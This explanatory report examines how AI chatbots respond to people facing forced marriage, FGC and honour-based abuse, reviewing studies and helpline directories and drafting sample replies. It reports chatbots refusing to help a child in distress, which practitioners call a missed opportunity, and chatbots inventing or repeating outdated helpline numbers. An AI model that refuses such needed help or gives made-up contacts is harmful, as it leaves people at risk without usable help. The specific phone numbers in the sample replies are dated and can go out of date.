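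In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) examined what happens when signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse emerge gradually. At the Oxford Internet Institute, they worked with three mental health support workers to write a conversation in which a user drops five such hints while asking for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend. One version puts all five hints in the 21st message, and the other spreads them across the conversation.

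Two of the support workers independently decided how strongly an assistant should respond in each case. For the most serious signs of abuse, they expected it to put the user's safety before the task. The models' replies changed when the hints were spread out, although the support workers' expectations hardly changed.

| Model | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out | Suggested any support, hints together | Suggested any support, hints spread out |
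|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

The last two columns matter most for referrals. A reply that suggests no support can't contain a useful contact, so Grok 4.3 gave no useful contact in at least 69 per cent of the conversations with scattered hints. The share without a useful contact could be higher for every model, because a vague suggestion to talk to someone also counted as support. The researchers didn't check whether any contacts given were correct.

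A sixteen-year-old might spend an evening asking a chatbot about her chemistry homework, a message from her aunt and what to pack for Pakistan. She might also mention that her father is keeping her passport, that nobody has booked a return flight and that her sister got married on the last trip. A teacher who heard all this might ring the Forced Marriage Unit, but the Oxford results suggest that some models would help her pack without referring her to anyone.

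Peart and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions, safety filters and memory that companies add to their products. Those additions could make the replies better or worse. The hints were the same every time, and the simulated user never responded to a question about her wellbeing, though a real girl might.

### Is the advice on abuse safe to follow?

Studies of chatbots' advice about abuse come closer to the situation of someone whose relatives watch her phone. But they mostly judge whether the advice is accurate and safe, and they don't report whether the helpline numbers work.

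Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions about partners who use technology to spy on, harass or control someone for their paper *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*. They put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for survivors of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. Experts compared 268 replies with guidance from trusted organisations. They found that 86 per cent were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way, and 60 per cent lacked an important safety warning.

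The missing warning was often that a change could alert the abuser or make him more violent. Changing a shared password may be good security advice in general, but a controlling husband will notice when he can't log in, and so would a father who has always been able to read his daughter's messages.

Specialist chatbots did no better than general ones. The experts judged 74 per cent of Aimee's replies unsafe, compared with 54 per cent of GPT-4o's. Ruth, which the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends, had the largest share of replies with inaccuracies, so a respected helpline's recommendation is not enough to show that a chatbot's advice is reliable.

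The researchers also asked 114 survivors how confident they would be about following the replies. Most felt at least somewhat confident, but their comments mentioned fear of making the abuse worse 72 times. One survivor, whose spouse paid the phone bill, expected an argument about why a separate phone plan was necessary. Others found the replies far too long, particularly Ruth's.

Survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between the replies that experts considered perfect and the flawed ones. This is a reason not to rely on users to spot a bad answer, but the evidence is weak because the comparison included only 22 perfect replies and the survivors were judging whether they could follow the advice, not whether it was correct. A false phone number would presumably be even harder to spot, since it looks like a real one.

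The models frequently suggested contacting domestic violence services or getting legal help. But every question in the study involved an intimate partner, so the study can't show whether a chatbot would detect that a victim's mother is helping to plan the forced wedding.

In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with web pages and forum discussions as sources of help. They took questions from an online forum about stalking and collected 250 replies from five chatbots. In the sample they checked by hand for accuracy, 19.6 per cent of the chatbot replies contained damaging guidance, compared with 17.3 per cent of the web pages and 13.3 per cent of the forum discussions.

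The gap between chatbots and Google is small, so a woman who searches Google instead of asking a chatbot may not get much safer advice. The researchers don't rank the three sources by overall safety. They found that chatbots can give polished, practical advice and still leave out suitable support services.

Privacy is another problem. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) reports that 16 of the 36 chatbots for survivors of domestic violence in a 2026 audit by Poveda and colleagues had no privacy policy. Without a policy, a user can't find out who can read her messages or how long the company keeps them, though a missing policy doesn't prove that the company misuses them. The figure doesn't measure whether the chatbots' contacts are correct.

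In their own study, Chang and colleagues found that a chatbot can miss the need for help even when someone describes the abuse. They wrote as a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone, and asked seven models to draft a letter apologising to him for refusing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote it. The other five sometimes did, at rates that depended partly on the language.

A daughter who has refused to marry her cousin might make a similar request. She may believe that she has hurt her parents and ask for help apologising. If the chatbot only writes the apology, she won't learn that anyone could help her refuse.

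### What carries over to forced marriage, FGC and honour-based abuse?

The tests measured different errors, and several of them can't show how common an error is.

| Test | Error it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pichowicz and colleagues | Another country's number | Whether specialist contacts are correct |
| Hart | Another country's number; no contact | How often each chatbot makes the error |
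| Futurism | Invented number; outdated name | How often Rufus made the errors |
| *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* | Possibly outdated number | Whether current chatbots do the same |
| Rein and colleagues | No contact; partly, wrong remit | Whether the numbers work; other countries |
| Study described by Science News | No suitable referral | Which error caused the failure |
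| Peart and colleagues | No suggestion to seek help | Whether the reply contains a correct contact |
| Prakash and colleagues; Tabassum and colleagues | Unsafe advice, but none of the five errors directly | Whether the contacts are correct |

Research on chatbots and violence has concentrated on building chatbots. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (2026) reviewed 40 papers, 26 of which described the development of specialist chatbots. Descriptions of how chatbots were built don't show whether they send people to the right place.

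Chatbots that overlook a user's location and give American numbers when she mentions suicide probably do the same when she mentions a forced marriage, since there is no obvious reason to expect better. The consequences could be worse, because the right service depends on other facts as well as her location.

In some ways, the suicide tests may overstate how well chatbots would help with these harms. Companies have worked for years on their chatbots' replies about suicide. California and New York also require companion chatbots to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but Peart and colleagues note that these laws cover only suicide and self-harm. A company can prepare a message with one national suicide line, but it is much less likely to have prepared a message for a woman in Mosul whose brothers have threatened to kill her.

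Those preparations could even lead a chatbot to refer someone to a service that handles a different problem. If a girl writes that she would rather die than marry her cousin, the chatbot may give her a suicide line and never mention forced marriage.

Older tests may make chatbots look worse than they are now. Prakash and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o and Claude from August 2024 and February 2025, and several companies changed their products after journalists reported errors. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 simulated conversations run by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. It found that leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

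This fits the Oxford results, in which every model did better when the signs of distress appeared together in one message. A woman who writes "my parents are forcing me to marry, I'm in Birmingham, who can I call?" probably has a better chance of a useful answer now than the older tests suggest. Answers may not have improved as much for someone who asks only how to apologise to her father, or what to pack.

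None of these percentages measures how likely a chatbot is to give a correct contact for forced marriage. To estimate that, researchers could write to chatbots as a seventeen-year-old girl in Leeds whose flight is on Saturday, then as the same girl in Lahore, and then as a mother in Freetown who wants to protect her daughter from being cut. They would need to repeat each request several times and in several languages. They should then check every contact with the service itself, and ask whether it would help this caller and whether its staff would contact her family.

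## Why do chatbots get contacts wrong, and what prevents it?

When a chatbot gives a wrong contact, it has probably made up digits, repeated a number that has since changed, copied one from a neglected web page, or picked a service in the wrong country. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, a chatbot that searches the web can still find an old leaflet.

### How a model produces a phone number

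A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a few digits. At each step, the model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, based on patterns in the text it learned from, and the software picks one of the likely ones. Unless the chatbot can search the web or consult a directory, nothing in this process checks the finished phone number against a list of real ones.

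Predicting likely text works well for Britain's emergency number, which appears on a great many pages. A small charity's number may appear on only a dozen, so the model may get the start right, because London numbers begin with 020, and then fill in plausible digits. It is also unlikely to leave the number out, because text that begins "You can call them on" nearly always continues with a number.

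A caller can still recognise a charity's name if a chatbot misspells it, but one wrong digit in a phone number connects her to a stranger or to nobody. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 98 per cent chance of getting each of the eight digits after the London code right. Its chance of getting the whole number right is then only about 85 per cent (0.98⁸).

People make copying mistakes too. *I'm worried about 'Honour'-Based Violence or Forced Marriage*, an advice page from the Welsh charity Llamau, gives an out-of-hours number for the Forced Marriage Unit with 7007 where the old number had 7008. A chatbot that repeated it would give people a wrong number without inventing it.

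### Old numbers stay online

A model learns from text that its developer collected up to a certain date. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) reproduces the instructions that its chatbot, Claude, receives at the start of each conversation. The April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 give January 2026 as the end of its reliable knowledge. Without a search, a model with that cutoff may still send a Swedish teacher to the Östergötland helpline, whose work moved to Uppsala in July.

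Much of what a model learns is also years older than its cut-off date. The Forced Marriage Unit's out-of-hours number shows how long an old contact can stay in circulation. In August 2020, the Foreign & Commonwealth Office (2020) wrote to a trade body for insurance brokers, asking brokers to update their web pages because its phone number was about to change from one ending in 1500 to one ending in 5000. People who call the Unit at night use the same number, so the change affected them too. The government's public advice page on forced marriage now gives the new number.

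More than six years later, the old number is still easy to find. It appears in Wandsworth Family Information Service's *Forced Marriage Unit (FMU)* and on a Tower Hamlets Council page that also lists email addresses at the ministry's former domain. The government leaflet *What is forced marriage* also has the old number, although officials updated the leaflet in March 2023, two and a half years after the change. A recent update date therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked the phone numbers.

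The old number may still connect. But these pages could make the old number more common than the new one in a model's training data, and the model would then be more likely to repeat the old one.

Sometimes the whole service closes. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, shut its helpline in May 2023. Nearly 70,000 people had used it the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Anthropic still instructs Claude to suggest another charity's helpline because NEDA's "has been permanently disconnected" (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, November 2026), so it evidently thinks Claude needs the reminder three and a half years after the closure. The instruction is sensible for one well-known American helpline, but no company is likely to write a similar one for every small hotline in Somalia.

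### How quickly a list goes out of date

If 10 per cent of helpline numbers change each year, a number has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of still being current after two years. If a chatbot lists four numbers from a two-year-old source, and the numbers change independently, the chance that all four are current is 0.81⁴, or about 0.43. More than half of such lists would contain at least one outdated number, even though each number is probably right.

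The chance that at least one of the four numbers is current is above 99 per cent, but the caller doesn't know which one, and she may have time for only one call. The four services may also do different jobs. If only the Forced Marriage Unit's number is outdated, the three general helplines may not be able to get her home from Lahore.

The assumption that the numbers change independently is doubtful, because a merger can change several numbers at once and one funding cut can close several charities. If the four numbers always changed together, the chance that all were current would be 0.81. The true chance is probably between 0.43 and 0.81.

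The chance that all four numbers are current depends heavily on the age of the source. If the source is only three months old, that chance is 0.9, even if the numbers change independently.

The 10 per cent is also an assumption, and there seems to be no good measurement of the real rate. ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that sells access to a directory of helplines, claims that half the information on some commonly used websites is out of date. At 10 per cent a year, half the numbers on a page would be out of date after six to seven years without updates, so the claim is plausible for neglected pages. But the company doesn't name the websites, and it profits if readers distrust them.

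### When the country is unknown

A chatbot sometimes has the approximate location of the user's device, but otherwise it has only what she tells it. Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4.7 to look up a person's location, if it had a tool for this, before asking her. This is convenient for weather forecasts, but a phone's location doesn't show its owner's nationality or where her relatives plan to take her.

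If she doesn't name a country and the chatbot can't look up her location, it may have only her language to go on, which is a poor clue.

Language can also affect the advice itself. Chang and colleagues at the University of Barcelona asked the seven models, in nine languages and without naming a country, to write an apology to a controlling boyfriend. They varied his reasons and how upset he was, repeated each version seven times, and collected 3,528 replies in June and July 2026.

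The five models that sometimes wrote the letter did so in 30 per cent of their replies in English, 64 per cent in Hindi and 80 per cent in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined 84 per cent of the time in English and 2 per cent in Chinese. A shortage of training text doesn't explain the pattern, because the five models declined more often in Catalan than in Spanish, which has much more text online.

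About two-thirds of the letters came in replies that also described the boyfriend's behaviour as control, manipulation or something similar. The five models declined 67 per cent of the time when he claimed to be keeping her safe, compared with 45 per cent when he spoke only of love or said that an earlier girlfriend had cheated on him. A brother who follows his sister to work may also say that he is protecting her, but the study can't show whether a chatbot would be as likely to decline his request.

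The study shows very little about referrals. The researchers recorded whether each reply pointed to a domestic violence service but didn't analyse the results. Under their scoring rules, a reply with a wrong or invented number could still get full marks for referral, with a separate note about its accuracy. Because the woman never names her country, it would often have been impossible to tell which helpline was right.

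Another team could extend this study with little extra work, because Chang and colleagues have published their codes for every reply and share the texts with researchers who sign a data agreement. That team could count the referrals in each language and check the phone numbers. Chang and colleagues sent their requests without the instructions that companies add to their products, so the consumer versions would need a separate test.

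A good answer in English is not yet evidence that a chatbot will answer well in other languages. The study didn't include Urdu, Bengali, Somali or Kurdish, which many people facing these harms speak at home.

### Which remedy fits which cause?

| Cause | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model fills in likely digits | Give no number from memory | The user may be unable to look the number up |
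| The training data ends on a date | Live lookup | The search may find an old page |
| Old pages outlive a number or service | Check the service's own contact page, or use a verified directory | Official pages can conflict, and directories contain errors |
| The chatbot doesn't know the country | Ask where the user is | She may leave before answering, and her nationality may matter too |

Live lookup means the assistant searches the web when it answers. This solves the problem of the cut-off date, but the search can still return old pages. A search for the Forced Marriage Unit's night number could find both the outdated leaflet and the correct advice page, both on the British government's website. An assistant that relies only on a site being official could pick either one. Choosing the number that appears on the most pages could also favour the old one.

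It is better to start with the service's own contact page and compare it with a second source. The FCDO settles this case by listing the number ending in 5000 for its own general enquiries. Lists of links are less reliable. In the *Forced marriage resource pack*, the Home Office warns that it doesn't maintain or update the outside websites it links to.

Website owners can help by publishing fewer copies of other organisations' numbers. In September 2026 Freedom Charity revised an article so that the charity's own number matched the one on its helpline page. For the Forced Marriage Unit's details, the article refers readers to that helpline page and the government's site. If the Unit's number changes again, the charity won't have to correct the article.

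If a parent asks how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give a child and Claude can't find the product's label, Anthropic instructs it not to state a dose from memory and to point the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. For helplines, Anthropic asks only for the most accurate and up-to-date information available.

The argument for the medicine rule also applies to helplines, because a small error can do harm and a better source usually exists. But the rule would be harder on some callers, since a girl with two minutes on her cousin's phone may not be able to search for a number the way a parent can read a medicine bottle. A national emergency number is a sensible exception once the chatbot knows the country, because these numbers appear often in models' training data and rarely change.

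Asking for the country is the cheapest remedy, and in Hart's test, knowing it was generally enough for a chatbot to correct its numbers.

### How ThroughLine checks its list

A verified directory is a list of helplines whose details someone regularly checks with the services. ThroughLine's directory matters most for chatbots, and the public can search it on the Find A Helpline website. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired ThroughLine.

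ThroughLine says in its customer FAQ that its staff score each service on a nine-point scale, and that a service must pass at least stage seven to be included. Staff get each service's details directly from the helpline and repeat this "regularly". They also test "selected" phone numbers and web addresses, and audit the list of services by country and topic.

An older version of the same ThroughLine page was more specific and gave a nine-month cycle. Suppose again that 10 per cent of numbers change each year. Just before a nine-month check, each number would have a 0.92 chance of being current, and all four numbers on a list would have a 0.73 chance. That is much better than the 0.43 for a two-year-old source, but still not good enough for a caller to rely on a single number.

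These descriptions come from the company itself, and no outside audit seems to have tested them. In its terms on one of the Find a Helpline sites, the company offers the service "as is" and doesn't guarantee that the information is accurate or available. A small company can hardly guarantee phone lines that other organisations run, but chatbot companies therefore can't assume the directory is always right.

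Published figures for ThroughLine's size differ. Reuters gives 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. ThroughLine claims more than 1,500 services in over 170 countries on its home page, but over 130 countries in its answers to customers. The pages probably date from different years, so ThroughLine, too, seems to have outdated pages online.

ThroughLine labels each service by country and topic so that software can show only the suitable ones. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* both explain that the companies choose helplines by the user's location. This should prevent the most common error in the tests, giving someone in Britain an American number, but it doesn't account for nationality.

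### Does the directory cover the three harms?

Six entries from four countries give a mixed picture.

| Country | Service listed | What the entry gets wrong or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Forced Marriage Unit | Old out-of-hours number; no mention of help for British nationals abroad |
| United Kingdom | Karma Nirvana | Listed for England only |
| United Kingdom | Forced Marriage & Honour Based Abuse Helpline | Listed for the whole of England, although it serves the West Midlands |
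| Sweden | Kvinnofridslinjen | Correctly listed as reachable only from inside Sweden, but it is a general women's line |
| Sierra Leone | Rainbo Initiative | No mention of FGC |
| The Gambia | A line for children and young people | Apparently nothing for an adult woman |

This sample is too small to estimate how much of the world the directory covers. It shows that the directory includes specialist British services, which a chatbot that offers only a suicide line would miss. The directory has much less for someone seeking help with FGC in the two West African countries, where the practice is common.

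Find Helpline's *Forced Marriage Unit* entry gives the old number ending in 1500, so either nobody checked it with the service or the check didn't catch it. The number may have been missed because it is in a free-text note at the bottom of the entry. If staff test only selected numbers, they may test the main one and skip the notes.

The same mistake appears in the version of Find A Helpline made for Match Group, which owns dating apps. A central directory lets someone correct a number once for every customer, but until someone does, every customer may get the wrong number.

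The Forced Marriage Unit's staff are caseworkers who can contact an embassy, but the entry also describes them as "trained and supportive counselors" who listen and show empathy. Find Helpline's *Forced Marriage & Honour Based Abuse Helpline*, about a service in Birmingham, uses almost the same sentence, so the wording probably comes from a template. According to its entry, the Unit helps everyone in the United Kingdom, so the friend of a British woman trapped in Pakistan might wrongly conclude that the Unit can't help her.

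Karma Nirvana describes itself as a UK-wide charity, but its entry in Find A Helpline gives its area as England. Walsall Council's *Karma Nirvana* lists its number as a "UK Helpline", and North Yorkshire Police's *Forced marriage support organisations* describes it as a charity for victims in the UK. If software applies the directory's label strictly, a woman in Cardiff or Glasgow may never see the main British helpline for honour-based abuse. The Birmingham entry has the opposite fault, since a woman in Newcastle could ring a service set up for another region.

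ThroughLine defines a helpline as free, confidential emotional support that a human gives without an appointment. This suits someone who needs to talk, but it leaves courts, lawyers and consulates out of the directory. A directory for these three harms would need to include them and state which nationalities each one can help.

Some countries may have no helpline to list. ThroughLine attributes this to small populations, a lack of money and expertise, and cultural or legal barriers. An empty result is frustrating, but safer than a number a chatbot has made up.

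Directories also need a rule for services that stop answering. Helpline Center's *Mental Health Guided Search Inclusion/Exclusion Policy* requires the organisations in its American directory to confirm their details every year. Staff may remove an organisation after several failed attempts to reach it. This rule would work well for short-lived hotlines, but it could also remove a small women's group that is too busy to answer emails.

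### A directory only helps if the chatbot uses it

Reuters reports that the AI companies hired ThroughLine for users at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. Taylor told Reuters that ThroughLine's scope had been limited to specific categories. The chatbot companies describe narrower triggers. OpenAI shows helplines when its systems detect possible mental or emotional distress, and Anthropic shows a banner when a conversation touches on emotional distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

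A separate detection system, not Claude, triggers Anthropic's banner. According to Anthropic's published protocol, this system also looks for people worried about someone else and for fiction about suicide. So a girl who calmly asks whether her father can cancel her return ticket might not see the banner, even though a girl writing a story about a character's suicide might. Once the banner has appeared, it doesn't come back for about two hours, so a girl who closes it early in the evening may not see it again when she explains what is wrong.

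Even if the banner appears, it may lead to the wrong kind of help. OpenAI warns that crisis lines aren't designed for legal or housing needs, and a girl who wants to escape a forced marriage may need a court order and somewhere to stay. To find those, she still depends on the chatbot's written reply, which is based on the model's training or what it can look up.

The simplest improvement would be to let the model search the directory whenever a user describes a threat from relatives. ThroughLine already offers software that other products can connect to. But this would be worth doing only after someone corrects the directory's entries for these harms.

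### What the laws require

Companion chatbots are ones people can use for something like a friendship. California requires their developers to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts, suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users to crisis services. Since November 2025, New York has required developers to make reasonable efforts to detect and address messages about these subjects, and to refer users to crisis services. Whether a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot depends on each law's definition.

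Peart and colleagues note that both laws require referrals only for suicide and self-harm. The laws therefore don't require a company to give a contact to a woman who writes that her brothers have threatened to kill her. If she also writes that she wants to die, the company must refer her to a crisis service, but a suicide line would normally be enough to comply.

California widened its rules in 2026 with a law on children's companion chatbots that takes effect in July 2027. Its crisis provisions, including alerts to parents, still concern suicide and self-harm. The law protects age-appropriate information about abuse, so a company may tell a sixteen-year-old about forced marriage services, but it doesn't have to. Other American states have been considering chatbot laws, and one may have gone further, so a company should check the current rules wherever it operates.

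European law doesn't fill the gap either. Peart and colleagues explain that the narrow definitions in Britain's Online Safety Act have so far excluded general-purpose assistants. Even if Parliament extended the Act to these assistants, the duties Peart and colleagues describe concern content that promotes suicide or serious self-harm. Chang and colleagues think a general consumer assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, a classification that would bring stricter obligations.

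A wider referral duty would give companies a reason to prepare for forced marriage as they have prepared for suicide. But if a law only required them to show a helpline, the cheapest way to comply would be to add a general domestic violence number to every reply that mentions a violent relative. Someone at that helpline might advise a girl to stay with her brother. Requiring companies to check each contact with the service, and to show the date of the last check, would do more to prevent the errors described here. Such checks would also have exposed the old number in the Forced Marriage Unit's entry years ago.

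## What should an assistant say to someone in danger?

A chatbot with a correct list of helplines can still put the wrong one first, place the right one too far down its reply, or tell a girl to talk things over with her father. People who work with victims of forced marriage already know a good deal about what to say first and what to leave out. Much of what they know also applies to a chatbot, which may be able to reply only once before someone takes the user's phone away.

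### The order of a good answer

*Afraid of being forced to get married*, a page on the Swedish youth health site UMO, covers the essentials briefly. It starts with a button for leaving the page quickly, gives the emergency number for anyone who needs immediate protection, and then names an organisation that helps young people at risk. An assistant can use a similar order, with a few additions.

1. Immediate danger. The emergency number comes first, with an example of when to call it, such as a relative blocking the door or a flight tonight.

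2. The few questions that change the referral. Before someone at risk travels, the *Multi-agency statutory guidance for dealing with forced marriage* has British professionals record her passport details, her parents' names, the address abroad and much else. An assistant can't act on most of this, so it should leave those details to the specialist. It needs to know which country she is in, how old she is and how soon something may happen. If she is abroad, it also needs her nationality.

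3. One or two checked contacts, with their opening hours and remit. The guidance asks professionals to make sure that an agency can handle the case before they refer anyone to it.

4. Who may find out. Professionals should be clear about when they can promise confidentiality, and an assistant should be just as clear about the service it recommends.

5. A fallback, in case nobody answers or the service can't help.

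Asking questions shouldn't delay safety advice. If the assistant doesn't know which country the person is in, it can still tell them to call the local emergency number and not to confront their family, and then ask where they are.

### Asking for her location

Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 Americans who work with young people, including social workers, teachers and therapists, about chatbots' replies to children in trouble. One was bothered by a chatbot that asked a child where she lived, because a child may not realise how much she is giving away. A girl whose brother reads her messages has another reason not to type her address.

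If the assistant doesn't know where someone is, it may send them to the wrong service, even within one country. mygov.scot's *Forced marriage abroad* directs people in Scotland to Scotland's helpline, and people elsewhere in the UK or already overseas to the Forced Marriage Unit.

Another practitioner in the study suggested avoiding the problem by giving the options for different ages instead of asking how old the child is. This also works for location when there are only two or three possibilities, as in "If you're in Scotland, call this number; in England, call that one." But if someone could be anywhere in the world, the assistant should ask which country she is in, explain that the right number depends on it, and add that she needn't give her town or name.

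### One contact or several?

The practitioners wanted the most useful contact at the top, and several warned that young people wouldn't read a long reply. A single number is easiest to remember and dial in a hurry, but if it fails, the person has no other contact to try.

Suppose each contact has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that none works is then 10% with one contact, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. Adding a second contact removes most of the risk, while adding a third removes very little and makes the reply longer.

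The second contact should be available when the first is closed, even if its staff know less about forced marriage. Karma Nirvana and the Forced Marriage Unit both open from nine to five on weekdays, so on a Saturday night having both numbers is no better than having one.

### A 16-year-old with a flight in nine days

A girl in Derby tells a chatbot that her family is flying to Pakistan in nine days. Her mother won't say when they are coming back, and her aunt has been measuring her for clothes. She thinks they are going to make her marry. A weak reply might look like this:

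> That sounds really stressful. Your parents may not realise how you feel, so you could choose a calm moment to talk to them, or ask an aunt or a religious leader to help. If you feel unsafe, you can contact the police, the Forced Marriage Unit, a domestic violence hotline or a trusted adult.

The reply is kind, but its first suggestion could lead her family to put her on an earlier flight, since the British guidance warns that families who learn of such fears may speed up their travel plans. The aunt may be helping to plan the wedding. The reply ends with four sources of help but doesn't give their phone numbers or opening hours, or say which to contact first.

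A better reply is more specific without being much longer:

> If someone is hurting you or trying to take you away now, call 999. At the airport, you can tell the police or any member of staff that you don't want to go. Please don't ask your parents about this yet. You can call Karma Nirvana free on 0800 5999 247 (checked August 2026), Monday to Friday, 9am to 5pm. It helps people of any age who are afraid of being made to marry. Tell them you're 16 and when the flight is. You don't need proof. They won't tell your family that you called. Because you're under 18, they may have to tell people whose job is to protect children. You can ask about this before you give your name. If you can't get through, speak to a teacher alone. Ask them to call the Forced Marriage Unit on 020 7008 0151 (checked July 2026) and not to contact your parents. Can anyone else read your messages?

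She should be able to reach the helpline before the flight because any nine days include at least five weekdays, although at Christmas some of those may be bank holidays. Karma Nirvana comes before the Unit partly because calls to its freephone number don't appear on mobile bills, according to its *FAQs for individuals*, whereas a call to the Unit's London number might.

The sentence about child protection is there because Karma Nirvana's own pages differ on confidentiality. On one page, the charity promises never to share a caller's details with other agencies without her consent. In its FAQs, it says it may have to notify the authorities if someone is at risk of serious harm, or if a child is suffering abuse or neglect. A planned marriage at 16 could easily count. The Unit can also inform social services without consent when a child is at risk of significant harm. If the chatbot just calls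 the helpline confidential, she may feel betrayed when a social worker contacts her.

One practitioner told Cha and colleagues that describing school staff as "mandatory reporters", though accurate, would probably terrify a child out of asking for help. A chatbot can instead explain in plain words what the staff will do, which is less frightening and tells the child more.

Advice on preparing for the trip can wait for a second message. If she can't get help before she leaves, Karma Nirvana's *I’m at risk of being taken abroad to get married* suggests hiding a metal spoon in her clothes. The spoon sets off the airport's metal detector, and staff may then take her to a private room where she can ask for help. The charity knows of cases in which this worked but doesn't say how many. The method depends on staff taking her aside without her parents, so speaking directly to an officer is better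 if she can.

### Should an assistant help a child plan to leave?

The girl in Derby might reply that she wants to run away tonight and take her little brother. In August 2026, Cha and colleagues published practitioners' reactions to two chatbots' replies to almost the same request, from a child who wanted to leave home with a little brother "without anyone noticing us". One chatbot refused to help and the other answered.

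Practitioners criticised both the advice and the refusals. One reply advised the runaway to find somewhere with safe housing, food and support. A practitioner said many of the students she had in mind were far too young to manage this, and asked where they would go if they had nobody trustworthy to turn to. Practitioners also objected to refusals across the different scenarios. One called refusal a missed opportunity, and another thought it would confirm what some children have heard all their lives, that they have nobody to rely on.

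The study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of which reply is best. Each practitioner saw only two or three of the 12 scenarios, so on average about three to five people judged each scenario, and the researchers don't report how many preferred each reply. They also chose pairs of replies that differed, so the study can't show how often chatbots refuse. The replies came from models available in mid-2025, and every practitioner worked in the United States.

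Practitioners also disagreed about involving parents. When one reply told a child to speak to their mother, one practitioner thought this could be very dangerous and another approved. On teenage pregnancy, one practitioner warned that telling a girl to talk to her parents could be life-threatening in some communities. The same applies to a girl who is refusing a marriage.

Directing a child only to adults has clear advantages. Unlike a chatbot, an adult can check that the place she is going to is safe. A twelve-year-old who slips out at night with a younger brother may end up sleeping outside or staying with someone who exploits them. Her parents can also report them missing, and police who don't know why they left may take them home.

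Yet the adults may fail her, and a girl determined to leave will be safer with a plan. For people aged 16 and over, the British guidance includes a strategy for leaving home, which suggests opening a secret bank account, leaving copies of important documents with a trusted friend, keeping spare clothes and cash somewhere else, having a separate phone, and arranging emergency accommodation. It also asks professionals to discuss how final the decision may be.

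The guidance assumes a professional is helping with these preparations. An assistant can explain the same preparations to a 16-year-old, but before she leaves it should also help her contact someone who can arrange a place for her to stay. With a younger child, or one who wants to take a brother, it shouldn't supply a route out of the house. It can help her tell a teacher, the police or child protection which children are in danger, since they can lawfully move the children. If someone is attacking her, whatever her age, she should get out if she can and call the emergency services.

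A girl under 18 who is told to find a shelter may be turned away. When PBS looked into forced marriage in the United States some years ago, it found that many domestic violence shelters could not legally accept minors. The rules vary by state and may have changed since, so somebody should call the shelter before she sets off.

### A student in the United States whose relatives hold her passport

A twenty-year-old from Jordan is studying in Ohio and living with her uncle. He has taken her passport, and her family wants her to fly home after her exams, in three weeks, to marry. A chatbot might tell her:

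> Taking someone's passport is wrong. You can report it stolen to the police and then ask your embassy for a replacement. The US State Department can also help people facing a forced marriage overseas.

Each suggestion would suit someone in a different situation. Her embassy may be able to replace the passport, but an official there might phone her father. The State Department's overseas service helps Americans, and she isn't American. A chatbot should consult Tahirih Justice Center's *Get Help* page for her, but that page also lists the State Department service's number, which the chatbot could easily give her by mistake.

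> If anyone threatens you or tries to put you on a plane, call 911. If you have time, start with the Tahirih Justice Center's Forced Marriage Initiative on 571-282-6161 (checked July 2026), Monday to Friday, 9am to 5:30pm Eastern time. It helps people of any nationality or immigration status, keeps what you tell it confidential and can help you find a lawyer. Speak to an immigration lawyer before you contact your embassy or drop any classes. Outside those hours, call the National Domestic Violence Hotline on 1-800-799-7233 (listed by Tahirih in July 2026) and explain that you're afraid of your relatives, not a partner. Use a phone your family doesn't pay for. Do you feel safe where you're sleeping tonight?

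The warning about classes is there because her permission to stay depends on her studies, and she could endanger it by dropping out to hide from her uncle. He can't end that permission by keeping her passport.

The assistant should check the second number with the hotline itself, because even a specialist's page can be out of date about other services. The same Tahirih page still lists the national suicide line under the name it dropped in 2022. Directories can also be wrong about the specialist. The National Human Trafficking Hotline's *Tahirih Justice Center* entry lists a number ending in 6187 and describes it as a named project manager's phone. Tahirih lists the number ending in 6161 on both its help page and its *Contact Us* page, so the assistant should give that one.

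The hardest choice in this case is probably whether to suggest the police or a specialist first. The police answer at any hour and can stop her uncle at the door, which Tahirih can't do. Karma Nirvana, itself a specialist, tells people in danger to call the police immediately. An assistant that always suggests a charity first could delay that call until it is too late to stop an abduction.

Many victims won't call the police because they don't want their parents prosecuted. If the chatbot suggests only the police, they may close the conversation. A specialist lets a victim ask questions before she commits to anything. She may also fear deportation, a concern Tahirih raised in its April 2025 statement "No Survivor Should Have to Choose Between Safety and Deportation". An enrolled student with valid status has less to fear from a police report than someone without papers, but she may not know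 that.

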